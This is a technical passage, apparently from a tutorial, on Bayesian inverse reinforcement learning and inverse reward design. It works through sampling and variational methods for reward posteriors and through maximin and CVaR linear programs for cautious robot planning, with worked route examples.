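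Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces computation by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward function. For a fixed policy, the values are linear in the reward, so the algorithm can quickly check whether the old policy is still optimal for the proposed reward function. If it isn't, a few rounds of policy iteration starting from the old policy usually find the new optimal policy.

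They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of proposals needed grows only with the square of the number of states, $N$. But the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. With $\beta$ fixed, such small rewards hardly affect what the demonstrator does, so the demonstration can't make any reward function much more probable than another. The paper argues that this is no real restriction because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy, but doing so does change the likelihood. If the rewards keep a fixed size, the same proof gives a bound that grows exponentially with $N$. The theorem is therefore little help when the demonstrations are informative.

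### When the evidence is a written reward

In inverse reward design, the evidence is a reward function that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, so a list of weights $w$ defines the reward function. They model Alice as someone who tends to write weights that produce good behaviour on her training map, as judged by the weights she really means. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ when she means $w$ is

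$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(w')\big)$$

where $\phi(\tilde w)$ lists the average features that a robot collects on the training map when it plans with $\tilde w$. The sum runs over every reward function Alice might have written, and becomes an integral if there are infinitely many. Here $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The posterior probability of $w$ is proportional to $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ times the prior.

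Suppose the training map has a short route with 6 steps and 4 grass squares, and a long route with 8 steps and no grass. Alice can write a reward that charges 1 for each step and 1 for each grass square, or one that charges only for steps. She writes the first, so the robot takes the long route. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives

| What Alice means | Short route | Long route | Probability that she charges for grass |
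|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and grass both cost 1 | −10 | −8 | 0.88 |
| Only steps cost 1 | −6 | −8 | 0.12 |

If both meanings were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that Alice cares about grass is 0.88. The long route is worth −8 under both meanings, so the numerator is the same for each and all the evidence comes from $Z(w)$. The meanings differ only in the value of the short route, which the robot learns by planning with the reward that Alice did not write.

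This model also explains why a robot can stay unsure about lava. If the training map has no lava, the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so it drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is then the same as the prior, even if Alice wrote a weight of 0. The robot in the paper's Lavaland experiment took this uncertainty into account when planning.

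Statisticians call this kind of posterior doubly intractable. The posterior's normalising constant cancels in the sampling loop because it is the same for all candidates, but $Z(w)$ differs between candidates, so it does not cancel. Computing each term of $Z(w)$ requires planning with another reward function that Alice might have written. With 1,000 such reward functions and ten minutes per plan, the planning takes about a week.

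Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of reward functions that Alice might have written and plans with each one. The resulting feature counts $\phi_i$ do not depend on the candidate $w$, so the robot can compute them once and use them for every candidate. The paper gives the formula as

$$\hat Z(w) = w \cdot \phi_w + \sum_i \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i)$$

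where $\phi_w$ lists the features the robot collects when it plans with the candidate itself. The first term is almost certainly missing its exponential. In the grass example, take the candidate that charges for both steps and grass, and let the other reward be the only sample. The printed formula gives −8 + $e^{-10}$, which is negative, so the likelihood would be negative too. The first term should be $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w)$.

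The paper reports that including the candidate's own term helped in practice. The example shows why if the only sample is the reward that Alice actually wrote. Without the extra term, both candidates get a likelihood of 1, and the posterior probability that Alice cares about grass stays at 0.5. Including the term raises it to 0.81, close to the exact value of 0.88, but requires solving one more planning problem for each candidate outside the sample.

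The second approximation, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the reward functions that Alice might have written with the trajectories that the robot might have followed:

$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi\Big)^{\beta}$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory on the training map. In effect, the robot plans once with Alice's reward, pretends that it has seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the resulting behaviour, and infers the reward from those. In the grass example, there are only two trajectories and each corresponds to one of Alice's options, so the answer is again 0.88. On larger maps the answers can differ, because MaxEnt-Z also counts trajectories that no reward function Alice might write would produce.

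MaxEnt-Z requires a sum over all trajectories for each candidate reward function, but no plans for alternative rewards. When transitions are deterministic, a Bellman backup with a smoothed maximum can compute this sum. This takes about as much computation as planning for the candidate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe explicit planning as a bottleneck during inference, and they suggest using approximate planners for complex environments. Adding training maps increases the work further. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the designer compares several reward functions on a batch of maps. To update the posterior, the program plans with each reward function on each map, so 5 reward functions and 20 maps require 100 plans.

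The posterior also depends on the reward functions that the model allows, and better planning would not fix a model that leaves out the right one. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, if the features of each square were the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants.

### Planner errors become errors of belief

If exact planning is out of reach, the likelihood has to come from an approximate planner, and the planner's mistakes distort the posterior. Suppose the demonstrator again takes Route B, but the robot's planner never finds Route A. The robot then compares Route B only with Route C:

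| Posterior after Route B | H1: X is harmful | H2: Y is harmful | H3: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner finds all three routes | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Planner misses Route A | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.86 |

The demonstrator's refusal to take Route A was the main evidence that X might be harmful, and a planner that misses the route can't use that evidence. Such a planner also assigns H2 a probability about 11 times too high, because Route A would have been by far the best route if Y were harmful.

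The error can affect later decisions. Suppose the robot moves to a map where it can either cross X, for a return of 10 if X is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, or take a detour with a guaranteed return of 8. With the correct posterior, crossing X has an expected return of 7.8, so the robot takes the detour. With the distorted posterior, the expected return is 8.8, so the robot crosses X even if its planner works perfectly on the new map.

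Small errors in estimated values can accumulate over a long demonstration. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the errors can change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of up to $e^{4\beta\epsilon}$ for each demonstrated action. With $\beta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50 demonstrated actions, the odds could be wrong by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, if every error favored the same reward function. Only errors that change the differences between action values in a state matter, because an error that is the same for every action cancels in the likelihood.

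One practical check is to take a few reward functions from the posterior and recompute their likelihoods with much more planning. If their relative probabilities change a lot, the original posterior partly reflects the planner's limits.

A better planner does not always give a better posterior, because the demonstrator's own planning is also limited. If the demonstrator did not know about Route A, then avoiding it is not evidence about X, and the correct posterior for H1 is 0.12. The likelihood should therefore include a model of how the demonstrator plans. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) includes such a model in a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. The method represents hypotheses about the demonstrator's intent as short Python programs and scores them using a model of a planner with limited rationality in choosing both steps and movements. This makes the likelihood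 more realistic, but the inference still requires planning.

### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

One way to avoid planning during inference is to use different evidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use judgments about which of two trajectories is better. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_2$ to $\tau_1$ is

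$$P(\tau_2 \text{ preferred} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_2))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\tau_2))}$$

The formula involves only two known trajectories, so evaluating it requires no planning. A neural network first learns to summarise each game screen as a short list of features. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The program adds up the features along each trajectory once, after which testing a new reward function takes only a few multiplications. For Atari games, a laptop drew 100,000 posterior samples in 5 minutes. If each proposal needed ten minutes of planning, drawing the same number would take 1.9 years.

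The posterior now depends on which routes someone compares, rather than on the planner. If someone tells the robot that Route B is better than Route A, the posterior for H1 is 0.22, as it was when the planner accounted for every route. If they compare Route B with Route C instead, the posterior is 0.12, as it was when the planner missed Route A. The method therefore assumes that someone supplies informative comparisons. It also assumes that the fixed features distinguish everything that matters. If the features are the same for X and harmless ground, no comparison can teach the robot to avoid X alone.

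### Sampling values instead of rewards

Computing optimal values from a reward function requires planning, but going the other way takes one line. If $q$ contains the optimal values, the reward must be

$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} q(s',b)$$

In the three-state example from the first section, the good state has a value of 4.41 and leads back to the start, which has a value of 3.79. Its reward is therefore 4.41 − 0.9 × 3.79 = 1.

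*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this in an MCMC method called ValueWalk. The method proposes values, computes the reward they imply, and uses the values for the likelihood and the reward for the prior. Because every step is a simple formula, it can calculate which changes would increase the posterior probability, and so propose better values. The researchers compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that makes proposals the same way. Successive samples are similar, so the times below are for the equivalent of one independent sample.

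| States in the gridworld | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with better proposals | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, better proposals make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with values gives a further 24-fold speedup. In the 9-state gridworld, the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

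ValueWalk suits priors that allow any reward in any state. If the robot has only a few candidate reward functions, as in the route example, almost any values ValueWalk proposes will imply a reward function that is not among them. Finding values that match a candidate requires planning for that candidate. Sampling is also slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours.

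### Fitting a distribution to the posterior

Variational methods avoid long sampling runs by adjusting the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, until it approximates the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains one neural network to give a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and another to estimate a single set of action values. A penalty keeps the rewards and action values roughly consistent. AVRIL never solves an MDP during training, and it took 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

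AVRIL gains its speed by tying all plausible reward functions to one set of values, even though different reward functions have different optimal values. This makes its posterior too narrow. It also learns only from the states in the demonstrations. In a small gridworld where the demonstrator always avoided a square with a reward of −30, AVRIL gave that square about the same reward as most others. Avoiding a square is evidence of a low reward only if the demonstrator could have entered it, and AVRIL had no model of the possible moves. A version with such a model corrected the mistake.

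*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines a variational method with ValueWalk's idea. Its method, QVIRL, learns a normal distribution over the optimal values, including how they vary together, and derives the reward distribution from it. The maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal, so QVIRL approximates it, and it also approximates the likelihood. The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random 64-state gridworlds, with demonstrations covering at most 25 states. A 90% interval from an accurate posterior should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90% of states, ValueWalk's in 89%, and AVRIL's in only 52%, even though the researchers had tuned AVRIL on similar gridworlds.

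QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces no posterior. Nobody can compute the true posterior for these games, so the scores don't show whether QVIRL's uncertainty is as accurate there as in the gridworlds. The method assumes that the Boltzmann likelihood describes the expert and that a normal distribution fits the values well enough. It learns only where it has data, so the researchers recommend adding trajectories from outside the expert's demonstrations.

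### Reusing feature counts

When rewards are weighted sums of features, an agent can also plan less by reusing policies it has already computed, as Sample-Z does. For example, it can compute the average feature counts of each of 200 policies, then estimate the best return under any new candidate reward function by taking the highest of the 200 weighted sums. At ten minutes per policy, the planning takes 33 hours, however many candidates the agent considers.

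The estimate can't be too high, because the agent could follow any of the 200 policies, but it can be much too low if none of them suits the candidate reward function. A collection without Route A gives the same distorted posterior as a planner that misses it. The agent should therefore include policies that are optimal for very different reward functions, and add new ones for candidates that end up with a high posterior probability.

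### The samples that a cautious plan relies on

As Brown, Niekum and Petrik note in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), a reward posterior is typically available only through sampling. The planner receives, say, 100 reward functions with a probability of 0.01 each. This is usually enough to estimate the mean reward, but cautious criteria depend on the few samples under which a policy does badly. The CVaR for the worst 5% is an average over five of the 100 samples. If the posterior probability that some ground is harmful is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that it is harmless in all of 100 independent samples. Reducing this chance below 5% takes about 300 samples, and many more if successive samples are similar.

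Approximate posteriors may also be least accurate for these unlikely rewards. In the gridworld tests, the researchers used each method's posterior to find the policy with the best average return over the worst 10% of reward functions. They scored the policies under ValueWalk's posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward. In the worst 10% of cases, the policy from ValueWalk's posterior scored 62.1 and the one from QVIRL's scored 49.7. A policy that maximised the mean return under QVIRL's posterior scored 49.0, so planning for the worst cases gained almost nothing there, and it lowered the mean return from 106.4 to 89.6. QVIRL's 90% intervals had looked accurate in the same gridworlds, so anyone planning for the worst cases should separately test how accurate the posterior is for unlikely rewards.

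## Computing worst-case and tail-risk plans by linear programming

An agent with a list of plausible reward functions can plan for the worst of them (maximin) or for the average over a stated worst fraction of them (CVaR). In a flat MDP with known transitions, both problems are linear programs because return is linear in the occupancy measure. They have the same flow constraints as the linear program for ordinary planning, plus a few extra constraints.

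### The maximin program

Suppose the list contains $K$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$. A policy with occupancy measure $\mu$ has $K$ possible returns, one for each reward function, and its worst case is the smallest of them. Taking the smallest of several numbers is not a linear operation, but a standard trick gets around this. The planner adds a variable $t$, requires it to be no larger than any of the $K$ returns, and maximises it:

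$$\max_{\mu \ge 0,\ t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K$$

together with the flow constraints. At the optimum, $t$ equals the smallest return, since otherwise the solver could increase it further. The planner then recovers the policy from the occupancy measure, as in ordinary planning.

For 10,000 states and 4 actions, the ordinary linear program has 40,000 variables and 10,000 flow constraints. A list of 100 reward functions adds one variable and 100 constraints. Remembering the past cannot improve the guarantee if the agent doesn't see its rewards. Grand-Clément proves this from the fact that every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state.

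Bellman backups can't replace the linear program, because they choose the best action in each state separately, while the worst reward function depends on the whole plan. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, a single decision, and an unknown number $u$ between 0 and 1. In state 1, the better action gives a reward of $1 - u$. In state 2, the agent can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that gives $2u - 1$. An agent that always starts in state 2 should refuse the gamble, which could lose 1. If the agent starts in either state with equal probability, refusing guarantees an expected reward of only 0, because $u$ may be 1. Taking the gamble with probability 0.5 guarantees 0.25, because the gamble's reward rises with $u$ while the reward in state 1 falls. The right action in state 2 therefore depends on what the agent might have received in state 1.

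### Why the best plan may toss a coin

In the route example, the best single route by worst case is C, which always returns 3. The linear program finds something better:

| | H1: X is harmful | H2: Y is harmful | H3: neither | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Route B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Route C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A with probability 0.625, B with 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 10 | 3.75 |

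If the robot takes Route A with probability $p$ and Route B otherwise, its expected return is $10(1-p)$ under H1 and $6p$ under H2. Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p = 0.625$. Mixing improves the worst case because A and B fail under different hypotheses. The mixture's mean return over the posterior is 8.125, only slightly below Route A's 8.2 and well above Route C's 3.0.

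Averaging the reward functions with weights 0.375 on H1 and 0.625 on H2 shows that no plan guarantees more than 3.75. Under this averaged reward, Routes A and B both return 3.75 and Route C returns 3, and a plan's worst case can't exceed its return under an average. Grand-Clément proves that matching weights always exist for a finite list of reward functions, and solvers report them along with the solution. Anyone can therefore check a claimed maximin value by running an ordinary planner on the averaged reward. The policy this planner returns can't replace the maximin plan, because here it might be Route A alone, which has a worst case of 0.

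Some optimal plan randomises in at most $K - 1$ states, because the program has only $K$ constraints beyond the flow constraints. With 100 reward functions, that is at most 99 of the 10,000 states.

The guarantee of 3.75 applies to the expected return under each hypothesis, so a single run can still go badly. The probability that X is harmful and the robot takes Route A is 0.1 × 0.625, and the probability that Y is harmful and it takes Route B is 0.2 × 0.375. The total chance of a return of 0 is therefore 13.75%, compared with 10% for Route A alone. If a return of 0 stands for a wrecked robot, the mixture makes a wreck more likely, and someone who needs every run to go acceptably should choose Route C.

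Mixing makes more sense when many results add up. An owner with eight robots can send five by Route A and three by Route B. The fleet then averages 3.75 under both H1 and H2, with no random choice of route.

Randomising can also be hard to justify to the people it affects. Grand-Clément gives a healthcare example in which two patients in the same condition could receive different treatments because of a random number generator. To rule this out, the planner has to require that each state has only one action with positive occupancy. That requirement isn't linear and turns the problem into an integer program, which known methods can take exponential time to solve.

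A worst-case criterion can also tie two plans when one is clearly better. Suppose the only choices are Route C and a Route D that returns 3 under H1, 3 under H2 and 9 under H3. Both have a worst case of 3, so the solver may return C, even though D is never worse. Grand-Clément's proof that some maximin plan avoids this problem also suggests a way to find one, which is to solve a second linear program that maximises the sum of the returns among the plans with the best worst case.

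### From a list to a continuous set

A modeller may know only limits on the reward, for example that the penalty for stepping on each of 20 terrain types is between 0 and 10 and that the 20 penalties add up to at most 30. The reward functions that satisfy such limits form a polytope, a region with flat sides, written as $\{r : Ar \le b\}$ with one row of $A$ and $b$ for each limit. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes uncertain rewards in this form. Demonstrations can also supply limits. If a modeller assumes that the demonstrator's return is within some amount of the optimum, each alternative policy gives one linear inequality in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the demonstrator's shortfall over the same set of occupancy measures that the planner uses.

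The worst reward function for any policy lies at a corner of the polytope, so in principle the planner could list the corners and use the maximin program. But the limits of 0 and 10 on 20 separate costs already give 2²⁰ corners, or about a million. Linear programming duality avoids the list. Finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is itself a linear program, and it has the same optimal value as its dual:

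$$\min_{r:\ Ar \le b}\ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;=\; \max_{y \ge 0} \big\{ -b^\top y \ :\ A^\top y = -\mu \big\}$$

The right side is a maximisation, and the planner also maximises over $\mu$, so it can choose $\mu$ and $y$ together in one linear program. This adds one variable per limit, or 41 in the terrain example. If the modeller tightened limit $j$ slightly, the guaranteed return would rise by $y_j$ per unit of tightening, so a large $y_j$ marks a limit worth investigating further. If the set has curved sides, as an ellipsoid does, the same approach usually gives a convex program instead of a linear one.

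A finite list of reward functions can be turned into a continuous set by adding all the averages of its members. This doesn't change the maximin return if the agent can't see its rewards, because a plan's return under an average is never below its smallest return on the list. It can lower the maximin return substantially if the agent does see them. In the one-action-pays example from the first section, an agent that sees its rewards can expect a return of 9.5, compared with 5 for one that doesn't. Adding the average reward function, which pays 0.5 for either action, removes this advantage from the guarantee, because every policy returns exactly 5 under that function.

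### Planning for the worst 10%

Maximin ignores probabilities, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 can determine the whole plan. Drawing more samples from the posterior can lower the worst case but never raise it. CVaR is less sensitive to a single extreme sample because it averages over the worst outcomes that make up a fixed fraction of the probability. Brown and colleagues use CVaR in their method, BROIL (Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning).

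The average over the worst cases looks awkward to optimise, because which cases are worst depends on the policy. BROIL uses an equivalent definition that avoids sorting them. Let $q$ be the fraction, let $p_i$ be the probability of reward function $r_i$, and let $J_i$ be the policy's return under it. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \max_{\sigma} \Big[\, \sigma - \frac{1}{q} \sum_i p_i \max(0,\ \sigma - J_i) \Big]$$

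Here $\sigma$ is a threshold, and the sum penalizes every return below it. Raising $\sigma$ by a small amount adds that amount to the objective but subtracts the same amount times (probability below $\sigma$)/$q$, so it stops helping once the probability below $\sigma$ exceeds $q$. For Route A and the worst 30%, $\sigma = 10$ gives 10 − (0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 4)/0.3 = 4. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the worst 30% consists of H1 with a return of 0 and H2 with a return of 6, and (0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 6)/0.3 = 4.

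A second trick removes the inner maximum. The planner adds a shortfall variable $z_i$ for each reward function and solves

$$\max_{\mu,\, z \ge 0,\ \sigma}\ \sigma - \frac{1}{q} \sum_i p_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sigma - \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ \text{ for every } i$$

with the flow constraints as before. A hundred reward samples add 101 variables and 100 constraints. (In the standard form in the BROIL paper's appendix, the shortfall term has a plus sign. It should be a minus, because otherwise the solver could improve the objective without limit by increasing $z_i$.) If each of 100 samples has a probability of 0.01, the worst 1% is a single sample, so the program gives the maximin plan.

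For the routes, the results are

| | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 30% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Route B | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Route C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A with probability 0.625, B with 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 8.125 |

Maximizing CVaR for the worst 10% or 20% gives the maximin mixture, and for the worst 30% it gives Route A. Grand-Clément's notes include an equivalent description of CVaR that explains the change. CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses, if it can multiply each by at most $1/q$. The weights that limit the return to 3.75 are 0.375 on H1 and 0.625 on H2. For the worst 20%, the adversary can raise H1 from 0.1 to 0.5, so it can use those weights. For the worst 30%, it can raise H1 only to 0.33, which is less than the 0.375 needed to make X look dangerous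 enough, so Route A becomes the best choice.

As the fraction rises past about 27%, the robot switches from mixing two routes to crossing X every time. Few people have a firm reason to prefer 25% to 30%, so it is sensible to solve the program for several fractions and see where the plan changes.

BROIL also lets the user maximise a weighted sum, $\lambda$ times the mean plus $1 - \lambda$ times the CVaR. The objective is still linear. When the CVaR covers the worst 10%, the robot keeps to the mixture until $\lambda$ exceeds 0.98, because Route A's mean is only 0.075 higher than the mixture's.

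The CVaR in this program covers only uncertainty about the reward. Under each reward function, the program uses the expected return, so it ignores bad luck from random transitions and from the robot's own random choices. Including that bad luck makes planning much harder. Grand-Clément shows that doing so amounts to planning against an adversary that can change the transition probabilities based on everything that has happened so far.

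### BROIL on a factory and on a laptop

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory with many machines whose parts are expensive to replace. Each machine ages through four stages, and at each one the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very large cost, which grows more likely as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and used the CVaR for the worst 1%.

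The best policy never replaces anything when all the weight is on the mean, but when all the weight is on the CVaR, it replaces parts with some probability at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate weights gave large improvements in CVaR for a small loss of expected return. Randomising is practical here because the factory can replace parts in a fixed share of its machines. However, the worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so anyone using such a policy should check it on a fresh set of samples.

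The researchers report that BROIL solves problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. A 60-by-60 gridworld, with 3,600 states, took 119 seconds on average. They compare this with a method that optimised the CVaR over random transitions, which took two hours on a gridworld of similar size. The 119 seconds don't include inferring the posterior, which can take far longer. In their timing tests on the machine problem, they used 200 reward functions when they increased the number of states, and 100 states when they increased the number of reward functions. A problem with many of both would take longer, because every reward function adds a constraint that can involve every state and action.

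### Worst cases need a reference point

BROIL's other experiment used a gridworld with red and white squares of unknown reward. The single demonstration reached the exit using only white squares and never visited the top right corner. The robot had to plan a route from that corner, where the shortest path crosses red squares. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and measured tail risk over the worst 5%.

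They tried two versions of the objective. When BROIL maximised the CVaR of the return, the robot took a shortcut through a red square. When it maximised the CVaR of the return minus the demonstrator's return, the robot avoided red altogether. An invented example with two reward functions shows how subtracting the same number from both plans can reverse the choice. The shortcut crosses one red and one white square, the detour crosses five white squares, and the demonstration crossed four white squares:

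| | White costs 2, red costs 3 | White costs 0.5, red costs 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Detour | −10 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Shortcut minus demonstration | +3 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Detour minus demonstration | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |

The detour looks terrible when judged by return, because white squares may have low rewards. But if they do, the demonstration's return is low too, so subtracting it removes most of that concern. The remaining concern is that red may be much worse than white.

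Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two earlier methods that try to match the demonstrator's feature counts. LPAL, which plans against the worst possible reward weights, avoided red but often took a long time to reach the exit. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL scored better, but they were scored on the combination of mean and CVaR that they maximise, under the same posterior, so no other method could have beaten them on that combination. The experiment illustrates how differently the methods behave, but it can't show which would do best under the true reward.

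The reference point matters for every worst-case criterion. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so demonstrations and written rewards usually don't determine the constant. This doesn't affect ordinary planning or planning for expected return, because the constant changes every plan's score by the same amount. A worst-case criterion compares returns across reward functions, so adding a different constant to each can change the result.

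The route table is an extreme case, because each route is the best single route when it is the reference. If we subtract Route A's returns from every row, A scores 0 everywhere, while B scores −6 under H2 and C scores −7 under H3. If we subtract Route B's returns instead, B scores 0 everywhere, while A scores −10 under H1 and C scores −7. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, another option can beat the reference only if it is better under every reward function. The reference therefore acts as a default, and the designer should choose one that would be acceptable when the robot knows too little to do better. Comparing each plan with the best one for each reward function gives minimax regret, which is much harder to compute.

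### Taking the worst case at every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned with the worst of a set of sampled reward functions, and they tried two ways of doing it. The robot can find the worst reward function once for the whole trajectory, as in the maximin program, or separately at every step:

$$\text{trajectory-wide:}\ \ \min_i \sum_t r_i(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{step-wise:}\ \ \sum_t \min_i r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

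Suppose crossing X costs 8 under one hypothesis, crossing Y costs 8 under the other, and a detour around both costs 10.

| | X is harmful | Y is harmful | Trajectory-wide | Step-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross X and Y | −8 | −8 | −8 | −16 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under the trajectory-wide rule, the robot crosses both X and Y, since exactly one is harmful and the damage is 8 either way. Under the step-wise rule, it takes the detour, because X counts as harmful while the robot is on X and Y counts as harmful while it is on Y, even though neither hypothesis makes both harmful. In effect, the step-wise rule enlarges the set of reward functions so that the reward at each state and action can take its worst value independently of the others. The step-wise score is never higher than the trajectory-wide score and can be much lower. If exactly one of 20 terrain types carries a penalty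 of 8 and nobody knows which, a route across all 20 has a step-wise score of −160, and the robot would accept a detour with a penalty of 150 to avoid a loss of 8.

The step-wise rule takes less computation. Taking the smallest reward for each state and action gives an ordinary reward function, which the robot can compute once and give to any planner. Value iteration works again, and so do the approximate planners for problems too large for a linear program. At least one optimal plan doesn't randomise.

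The experiments took place in Lavaland, the gridworld version of Alice's story. The robot planned cautiously on the test maps, the only ones with lava, using the posterior it had inferred from Alice's reward function. The researchers counted the share of runs that touched lava and compared it with that of a robot that took Alice's reward literally. There were four versions:

- **Unforeseen terrain.** The robot has a separate feature for lava, but Alice never tested its weight.
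- **Disagreeing sensors.** Two sensors identify every terrain correctly in training. On the test maps, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements per square. Alice's reward is a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- **Classified observations.** A classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target labels each square first, and the reward depends on the labels.

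The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. In the first two versions, it reliably avoided the problem. For example, when the sensors disagreed, it went to a target that both recognised. The results were similar with raw observations. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the robot evaluated it.

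In a preliminary comparison, the step-wise rule avoided lava much more robustly than the trajectory-wide one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because they had a limited number of posterior samples. The step-wise rule needs each terrain type to be penalised in at least one sample, but it can be a different sample for each type. The trajectory-wide rule needs a single sample that has the worst values for all the types at once. Suppose there are three unfamiliar types, and each sample penalises each of them with probability 0.1, independently. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every type is penalised in at least one sample, but only a 5% chance that at least one sample penalises all three.

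If this explanation is right, the step-wise rule's pessimism made up for a poor approximation of the posterior, and its advantage should shrink with more samples. The measure also favoured pessimism because it counted contact with lava but not the length of detours or failures to reach the target, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

The same comparison tested three reference points. One set the starting state's reward to zero under every reward function, which encourages the robot to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another used the average features the robot would collect on the training map, so the robot tends to reproduce its training behaviour. The third subtracted a measure of how much reward was available on the whole map. The training features worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant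 the robot could usually find a path much like the ones it knew. The training features would help little on a map without such a path, and the researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

### Avoiding unfamiliar good things

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, even valuable things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, using the example of a giant pot of gold. If the training maps contained no gold, the posterior includes reward functions that penalise it, and the robot plans only for those. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that a car that plans only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

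Giving the mean some weight helps when the possible loss is small. Suppose picking up an unfamiliar object is worth 100 or −1 with equal probability, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The worst case and the CVaR for the worst 10% are both −1, so a robot that maximizes either one leaves the object alone. The mean is 49.5, so under BROIL's combined objective the robot picks up the object once the mean has a weight of more than about 2%. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 1, the mean is 0, and no weight on it makes picking up the object better than leaving it alone.

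The right weight therefore depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the vacuum cleaner has much less to lose by carrying on. No single choice of weight and fraction suits both, and the posterior doesn't determine either value, so someone has to choose them for each task. For the pot of gold, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be better for the robot to ask its designer.

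## Recognising the robust criteria that stay hard

When the transitions are known and the possible reward functions are given as a list, maximin and CVaR over the rewards can be optimised by linear programming. Several criteria that seem just as natural are NP-hard to optimise, even for flat MDPs. In each case one feature causes the difficulty, and removing it usually makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

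### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy under a reward function is its shortfall from the best policy for that reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the route example, the best available returns are 10 under H1, 6 under H2 and 10 under H3, so the regrets are

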